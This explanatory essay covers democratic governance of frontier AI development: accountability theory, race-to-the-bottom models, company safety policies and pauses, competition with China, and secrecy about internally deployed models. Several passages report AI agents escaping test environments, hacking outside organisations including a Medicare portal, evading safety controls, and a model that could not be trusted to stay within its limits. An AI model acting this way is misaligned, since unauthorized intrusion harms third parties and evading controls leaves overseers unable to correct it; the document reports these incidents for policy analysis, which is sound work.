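# Democratic and transparent governance of advanced AI development

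## What is being proposed, and what accountability means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the work of building them. Each model is a very large neural network that acquires its abilities through training, which automatically adjusts it to huge quantities of text, code and other data. Developers do not program these abilities line by line, and some come as a surprise. Training on this scale costs so much that few companies attempt it. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Laws generally identify frontier developers by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 operations, above which legal duties apply. Some laws also consider a company's size. California's law has a category for "large" developers, starting at $500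 million in revenue. Lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

At present these companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI themselves, including what to train and when. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long opening phase of training) for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, in the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026). The company made this decision itself and could equally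 have chosen to go ahead in November.

The companies also choose which models to use internally, before or without any public release. This internal deployment matters more now that models help build their successors. In the limiting case, called recursive self-improvement, they would do so with little or no human involvement. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to develop future ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Companies also decide what to release, to whom and with what safeguards, and what to tell outsiders. The leading developers publish a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a result crosses a threshold. With a new model they usually publish a system card, a report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

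The proposal would let the public see companies' decisions about advanced AI and make the companies answer for them, so that these decisions are no longer left to private competition. Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, argued for this in Persuasion (2026) after Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos, a model able to find unknown security flaws in every major operating system. She wants independent testers to examine such models before release, standard public reports on their risks, protection for employees who speak out, and legal liability for foreseeable harm. A former UNESCO official goes further in The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026), claiming that no other sector lets companies judge for themselves whether their products are safe to release. That claim is too strong, because American carmakers certify their own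 vehicles, although they must meet federal standards and a regulator can order a recall.

In 2023 the demand was largely for open proceedings, and in June 2025 Amodei was still asking only for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress after many of their candidates promised firmer control of AI.

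No federal statute has followed so far. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as the Associated Press (2026) notes in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Some bills and drafts in Congress would require a third-party audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims. Others would make developers report safety incidents, such as unauthorized access by a model or the theft of its weights. Three senators want a safety board in the Department of Commerce, which already houses the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Amodei's list includes embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Lawmakers also disagree about preemption,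 which is when federal law overrides state law, though the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) finds that Democratic proposals mostly treat federal rules as a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. It also warns that presidential vetoes and the Senate's 60-vote rule may keep many of these bills from becoming law before the 2028 election cycle.

### Bovens's definition of accountability

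Nearly everyone in this debate uses the word "accountable", often to mean little more than well behaved. A stricter sense comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable, and he defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court or an audit office, or sometimes a single person such as a minister or a journalist. Applying this definition to an AI company means asking four questions.

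1. *Who must answer?* It may be the company as a whole, its chief executive, or the people who ran the tests. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands": a decision passes across so many desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what.
2. *To whom?* There has to be a particular forum. An explanation addressed to the world in general does not count, because nobody in particular has the job of examining it.
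3. *With what information?* The actor must supply facts about its conduct and reasons for it, and the forum must be able to ask for more.
4. *With what consequences?* They can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement often relies on parliament to act.

Bovens's own list of questions ends instead with why the actor feels compelled to answer. He puts the consequences in his definition of accountability and defends including them against scholars who think that reporting and debate are enough. In his view, the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information.

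Suppose testers at a California company find that its new model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. A rival is about to launch something similar. The managers add some safeguards, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025), the company must then publish a report. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, lists the required contents as the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way for users to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

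It is clear enough here who must answer, at least at the level of the company. The information is partial, because the company writes the summaries itself and lawmakers removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The company posts its report on a website, but no forum hears its case for release, and no official has to ask why the managers thought the risk acceptable. The decision also carries no consequences under the act, because a company that publishes honestly and follows its own safety framework has met its duties, however poor its judgement. Courts remain a forum for anyone the model injures, but only after the damage, and a victim would have to trace an attack back to the model.

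The definition has limits when applied to AI. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor explains what it has already done, whereas control is broader. A law that forbade training runs above a certain size would control a company without making it account for anything, but a regulator that heard the company's reasons and could then veto a release would do both. Bovens was also writing about bodies that exercise public authority, and a private company can reply that it owes its account to shareholders, customers and the courts. The case for public accountability therefore also needs the premise that decisions about frontier AI put risks on people who hold no shares, bought nothing and had no say.

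### Transparency, accountability and democratic authorization

People debating AI governance often conflate transparency, accountability and democratic authorization, but any of them can exist without the others. Transparency is the release of information to the public or to a named body such as a regulator. Accountability is the relation that Bovens describes. Democratic authorization is a mandate given to rule-makers by the people their rules affect.

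The hacking incidents of July 2026 are an example of transparency without accountability. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic disclosed intrusions into three organisations. Twenty-nine House Democrats then asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents and whether they had evaded its safety controls, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Others told Anthropic that it had yet to release the relevant logs. The Democrats were in the minority and could not compel an answer, and MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* recorded no public response from either chief executive at the time. Disclosure had still given the lawmakers something to ask about, which is why Bovens counts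 openness as a precondition of accountability. In September, ten House members from both parties objected to relying on "self-selected public reporting", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

The Oversight Board is a useful example of accountability without a democratic mandate. Meta launched it in 2019 to review the company's decisions about content on its platforms. The board can overrule Meta in individual cases, and it publishes its reasons. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend a similar body for AI companies, with secure funding and control over its own membership. Both sit on the board, so they are judging its performance as insiders. But the board's authority comes from Meta's decision to create it. Nobody elected its members, and no legislature told them to judge Meta by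 international human rights law.

Elected officials can also handle AI policy out of public view. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives briefed senators. The press and public could not attend, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg, who wrote *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), had asked Schumer at the time to open the meetings and release the materials. The senators had a clear electoral mandate and voters could still vote them out, but voters had no way to judge what the senators heard or how they weighed it. An elected administration can act in the same way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the restriction ended within weeks through informal negotiation. *Regulating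 AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes this episode as one of the government's improvised fixes.

### Democratic governance and wider access

"Democratising AI" also has several meanings, and the most common one has little to do with who makes decisions about AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four. Democratising *use* means making AI tools easily available to many people, as when Microsoft promised to build AI into every application. Democratising *development* means helping more people take part in designing AI, as when over a thousand volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means distributing the money more widely, for instance through taxes or a "windfall clause", a company's binding commitment to donate part of its profits once they exceed a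 set share of world output, such as one per cent. Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including those about its use, development and profits.

These aims can conflict. Few people would benefit from open access to an AI system for drug discovery, and someone could use it to design toxins. A public that understood this might vote to restrict the system, and democratic governance would then reduce access. Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence in such cases, because wider access is good only to the extent that it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They discuss Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who warned against leaving powerful technology to "a centralised, unelected entity" and gave this as a reason for publishing his company's models for anyone to download. They point out that publication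 spread control over the technology, but the company made that decision alone, and Mostaque did not say who should make such an important decision.

The looser usage is common in research as well. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language technology and machine learning that use the word, and found that 59 per cent did not explain how the democratization would come about and 75 per cent gave no goal for it. The goals that were given were mainly access and use. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines a democratic process as one in which the participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. A free download does not meet that definition, but an election does, and so does a citizens' assembly, in which a group of citizens chosen by lot study a question, deliberate and make recommendations.

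Seger and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty in the argument for governance. Frontier AI affects people everywhere, but parliaments and regulators work within borders, so a mandate from American voters comes from only some of the people affected. Existing institutions can also get stuck in old political disputes.

### The case for leaving the decisions with the companies

The main opposing view is that competing private companies handle a fast and technical field better than public bodies would. Even supporters of regulation concede that governments are slower. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A company can change a safeguard overnight,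 but a statute takes years, so a rule drafted for one generation of models may not fit any in use by the time it takes effect. In September, President Trump also argued that restrictions could help China in its rivalry with the United States, and that the government already had sufficient criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies. Amodei instead concludes that Congress needs to start now because it is slow.

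Perhaps the more serious argument is that competition disperses power. While several companies compete, none can dictate terms to the rest, customers can change supplier, and researchers who distrust their employer can join a rival or found one. An agency that had to approve every frontier model would concentrate power. Its mistakes would affect the whole field at once, and a government could use it to reward friends or punish critics. The Commerce Department's intervention of June 2026 lends some support to that fear. But five companies are not many, and people who never bought their products cannot switch to a competitor.

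Another problem is that the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Hickok herself told a House committee in 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage the changes under way. The White House took a similar line in its March 2026 framework, which urged Congress to create no new regulator and to rely on existing sectoral agencies and industry-led standards. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, calls that a power grab by the industry, but people who are not allies of the industry also worry about ill-informed regulation. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy analyst Dean Ball warned that a misinformed public could pass harmful laws, and argued that companies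 should therefore have to disclose more. They attributed part of the gap in expertise to companies no longer publishing their research.

This defence leaves open how rivalry affects the companies' own caution. Each developer in a race gains by finishing first, which gives it a reason to spend less on safety. The competition that keeps power dispersed may therefore make all of them more reckless.

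## Why competing companies cut safety

A company in a race may cut safety even though its managers know the risk and would rather not take it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard account of how this happens. The paper predates both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

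A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", the loss it feels when somebody else wins. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. A large enough commercial stake would have the same effect as hatred.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Going just below that line is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, because that is the chance that its hurried AI works. Staying back is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore stays back as long as

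*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the rival to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can sustain 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. It cannot sustain a higher level. If it tried 0.8, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. The rival would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to follow.

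The effect of a legal minimum safety level can be worked out from the rules of Armstrong and colleagues' model, although they do not study one. If a regulator could hold both teams to at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could never exceed 10 per cent, whatever the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 it would fall to zero, because the rival would have to go below 0.7 to beat a leader who took every precaution, and the law would forbid that. A minimum that binds only the leader would work much less well. The rival would win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be about 40 per cent in both cases. At the lower enmity, that is the same risk as without any rule, but the less capable team wins.

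The example also shows why outsiders might want a say. A disaster would hit everyone, including people with no part in the teams' enmity. People who own no part of either company mostly do not mind which one wins, so their *e* is close to zero and they would choose total safety. The race produces a level of risk that neither they nor the leader would choose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on work by Askell and colleagues, similarly concludes that every company invests less in safety than it would like and that they all end up in much the same relative positions.

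The model simplifies by assuming that each team chooses once, the winner takes everything, and everyone knows what *s* is. In reality, nobody can measure *s*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously adjust how fast they develop AI, from a full stop to maximum speed, instead of choosing once. Meanwhile, safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Tied firms both pause if they are only a little above that level, but race if they are far above it. Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all favour slowing down. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can possibly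 develop, racing remains an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by being the only one to stop.

### Whether openness makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that disclosing information about teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to races at full enmity in which capabilities range from 0 to 2.

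| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that does not know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and usually it would not. When capabilities are public, a close second knows that a small cut would put it in front, and the leader knows this too. A team with a long lead has less reason to cut safety, but safety cannot rise above 1, so the extra safety in those races does not make up for what is lost in close ones. However, when enmity is low and cutting safety brings a large advantage, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, though it is still safest for them to know neither.

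The last column is a problem for anyone who relies on competition to disperse power, because more teams usually mean more danger in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, but that would leave fewer people in control of the technology.

The finding on information applies only to capability. In the model, each team correctly anticipates how much safety the others will choose, so the finding is not evidence that publishing safety practices does harm. The remedies depend on that kind of openness, because a regulator cannot enforce a minimum level of safety it cannot observe. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy about capabilities can interfere with trust and make agreements between teams harder to reach.

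*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a more direct reason to publish safety information. In a simplified version of its game, each of two players either always develops safely or never does. Two safe players earn 59 points each, while a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. If the risk of disaster from unsafe development is below about 52 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above about 92 per cent, it is for both to be safe. Between those figures, each player does best by copying the other. A company then has a selfish reason to be cautious if it has good evidence that its rival is cautious, but a reason to cut safety if it suspects that its rival is not.

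Even secrecy about capability looks less attractive once firms can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain. That makes sense, because a firm that cannot see its rival's hidden capabilities cannot tell whether the rival is keeping to the slower pace. The 2013 result applies to teams with no agreement to protect.

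The two kinds of information are hard to separate. When a system card reports how well a model finds software flaws, the public learns about a danger and competitors learn how far the company has progressed. Armstrong's result is a reason to consider who receives such details, and perhaps to give some of them to a regulator or auditor instead of publishing them. It doesn't justify concealing how a company tests its models or whether it follows its own rules.

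### Promises that depend on rivals

The best evidence that companies reason this way is Anthropic's change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic blames a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

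In an appendix, Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, which is very close to the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, in which the leader's caution shrinks with its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to do at least as well as they do. This second promise cannot take effect unless competitors reveal enough about their safeguards to convince Anthropic.

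OpenAI had already made a similar exception for itself. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must, among other conditions, publicly acknowledge the change and determine that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These texts show what the companies expect of each other, but not that either has lowered its safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author pushed for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The new version added regular risk reports. According to the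 policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that does not commit it to pausing. Outsiders could once have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it did not pause, but they would now have to argue about the size of its lead.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies' conduct since the summer fits the model less well. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act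 unilaterally in the meantime". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that Meta was speeding up at the same time.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own pause. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, halted new product features, and required each team to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The article adds that neither company was stopping.

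News broke at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers found during testing that they could not rely on the model to stay within the limits they set. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. Anthropic then delayed pretraining for at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

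A company that cared only about finishing first would have done none of this, but the companies' behaviour is consistent with a more careful account of the race. The July incidents made the danger concrete, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a higher risk of disaster is one factor that favours slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic were also among the leaders, who have the most room for caution in the 2013 model. The pauses were also short. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted a new Claude model and a worldwide rollout of a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT in the first week of October.

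People dispute how much Anthropic gave up by its latest delay. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The same article quotes a social media user who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting this as moral restraint. It also reports that in its October prospectus for investors, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month and said it was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. If so, Anthropic had at least given this explanation before Amodei published his essay. Outsiders cannot find out whether the model would have been ready in November anyway.

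The length of Anthropic's new waiting period may be better evidence of what competition does. Acting alone, the company chose 14 days, while its chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Global News attributes the gap to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Amodei replies that even a short wait keeps the company from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Still, he wants a wait at least four times as long when competitors have to observe it too.

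### The "race to the top"

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives companies towards lower standards, but he thinks a careful company can push the other way. He calls this the "race to the top", and it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract good researchers, and when someone accepts a job because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

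This would change how teams score in the 2013 model, where safety only subtracts from capability. If safety also attracts talented staff and loyal customers, a company regains some of that capability and can be more careful without falling behind. The argument is plausible for measures that recruits and customers can see and that reduce capability only slightly. It is weaker for a long pause, which gives rivals months to catch up.

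Most of the evidence comes from Amodei himself, though one public episode supports him. In September he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. But Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause because it could not count on other companies to do the same. The pledge had been in its policy since 2023, partly as an example to them.

Amodei concedes that his strategy has a "real tension". A company has most influence over the others when it leads, but by leading it speeds up the whole field. Some critics think this defeats the purpose. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, believes that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but says that a safety-minded company building frontier AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes both Shapira and David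 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks instead accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it, though Albergotti thinks the fear is genuine.

Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state laws and stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, Bullock concluded that people should judge the company by its actions. As a fair test, he has also proposed writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

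### Slowing down and the lead over China

The usual objection to any slowdown, voluntary or legal, is that China would not join it. Vice President Vance has warned that if America pauses for safety, Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects these and similar statements from both parties. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". People who worry most about AI have reason to take this objection seriously, because if the technology will be as powerful as they expect, it matters a great deal whether an authoritarian state gets it first. Amodei shares that concern and rejects a full pause partly because of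 it.

A law passed by Congress would not apply to developers in Beijing or Hangzhou. This is the case in the worked example where the safety minimum binds only the leader. The more capable team obeys it, and the other team takes fewer precautions and wins.

The reply is that Chinese companies, unlike the model's second team, depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train their models on the outputs of American ones (called distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy specialised training data after its price has dropped. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the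 think tank IFP estimates that distillation halves that lead.

ChinaTalk therefore expects different kinds of slowdown to have different effects. If American companies developed at the same speed but released each model six months later, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for those six months, and the American lead might stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computation than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that ordinary safety rules would cost too little to affect the outcome.

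These estimates are rough. IFP based its figure for distillation on scarce evidence, and American companies are now trying to prevent the practice. Anthropic says early signs suggest that its countermeasures have cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the countermeasures last, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month. With a seven-month lead, American companies could delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but they could not stay ahead through an open-ended halt that China did not join.

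*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races raises its own risk of catastrophe, makes its opponent more likely to race, and may gain less from winning than it expects. Supporters of racing, by contrast, see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It is hard to test whether racing makes an opponent more likely to race when both sides are already racing. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count of 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese companies in September, the month President Trump told American developers that "whoever wins AI, wins".

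The China argument is also stronger against a company slowing down alone than against a law covering all American developers. A company that slows down alone loses some of its lead over its American competitors, who are seldom more than a few months behind, as well as over China. A law that delayed all American developers equally would leave their order roughly unchanged and reduce only their shared lead over China.

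## What AI companies keep secret and how it comes out

A law that delayed every American developer equally would need someone to check that they were all waiting. Outsiders cannot do this at present because they seldom know which models a company has before it announces them, and they know even less about what the company uses them for.

### Models in internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, collected the little public evidence on the gap between a model's internal use and its release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Outsiders know about these cases only because the companies or their staff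 mentioned them, usually long afterwards.

A model used inside the company may also behave differently from the public version. Developers often experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may have access to the company's code and computing clusters, and could in principle have permission to change the training or monitoring of its successors. A company risks losing customers and damaging its reputation if a model it sells misbehaves, but it has weaker reasons to protect its own staff from the same faults. Stix and colleagues also expected companies to start keeping their best models to themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer than the income from selling it, and releasing it would let competitors study it.

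Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of this was conjecture, but OpenAI has since confirmed part of it. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 was experimental and for internal use only, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties mainly apply once a company releases a system to outsiders. Release also brings informal scrutiny, because users find faults and often get them fixed by complaining in public. Outsiders can't scrutinize a model in this way if they don't know it exists.

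AI companies rarely publish their training plans or say how much computing power they used to train a model. They also choose which safety tests to report and when. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, so during that time outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model. OpenAI issued no system card at all for GPT-4.1. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized both companies for this.

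Companies also decide what to reveal about how much of their research AI now does. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and they can learn little from it about whether AI also chooses the experiments, which matters more for recursive self-improvement. A bill that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting would add disclosure and audit requirements on AI's role in research, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

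### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have tried to measure how much companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 indicators about its flagship model, each worth one point. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build products.) Some indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. Others cover its abilities, risks and safeguards, or its use and effects. The researchers gather what each company has disclosed, score it and let the company contest the result.

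| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Material already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports, plus the researchers' own searches for six companies |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method, which let companies publish new facts in their reports. On average, they did so for 16.6 indicators. That is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that some information stays private only because nobody has asked for it in an organised way.

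The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced many indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored low. Without them the average is about 49, so they account for almost half of the fall. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, while Amazon lost only two points under the same new rules.

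Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ranked Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a high one. Most companies publish results from safety and capability tests, but seldom in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so a model may score well partly because the answers were in its training data.

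A company can score high on the index without being safe, or even disclosing accurate information. IBM, which does not build frontier AI, scored 95. Disclosing the water used in training earns as many points as naming the outside parties who assessed a model's risks. Most important, the index concerns flagship models, and none of its indicators covers which unreleased models a company is running or how much of the company's research those models do. A company could therefore score very well and still conceal the facts that matter most for controlling the pace of development.

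### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay in reporting an incident began before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time. An OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without an account or password, and it read internal files and wrote a file of its own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

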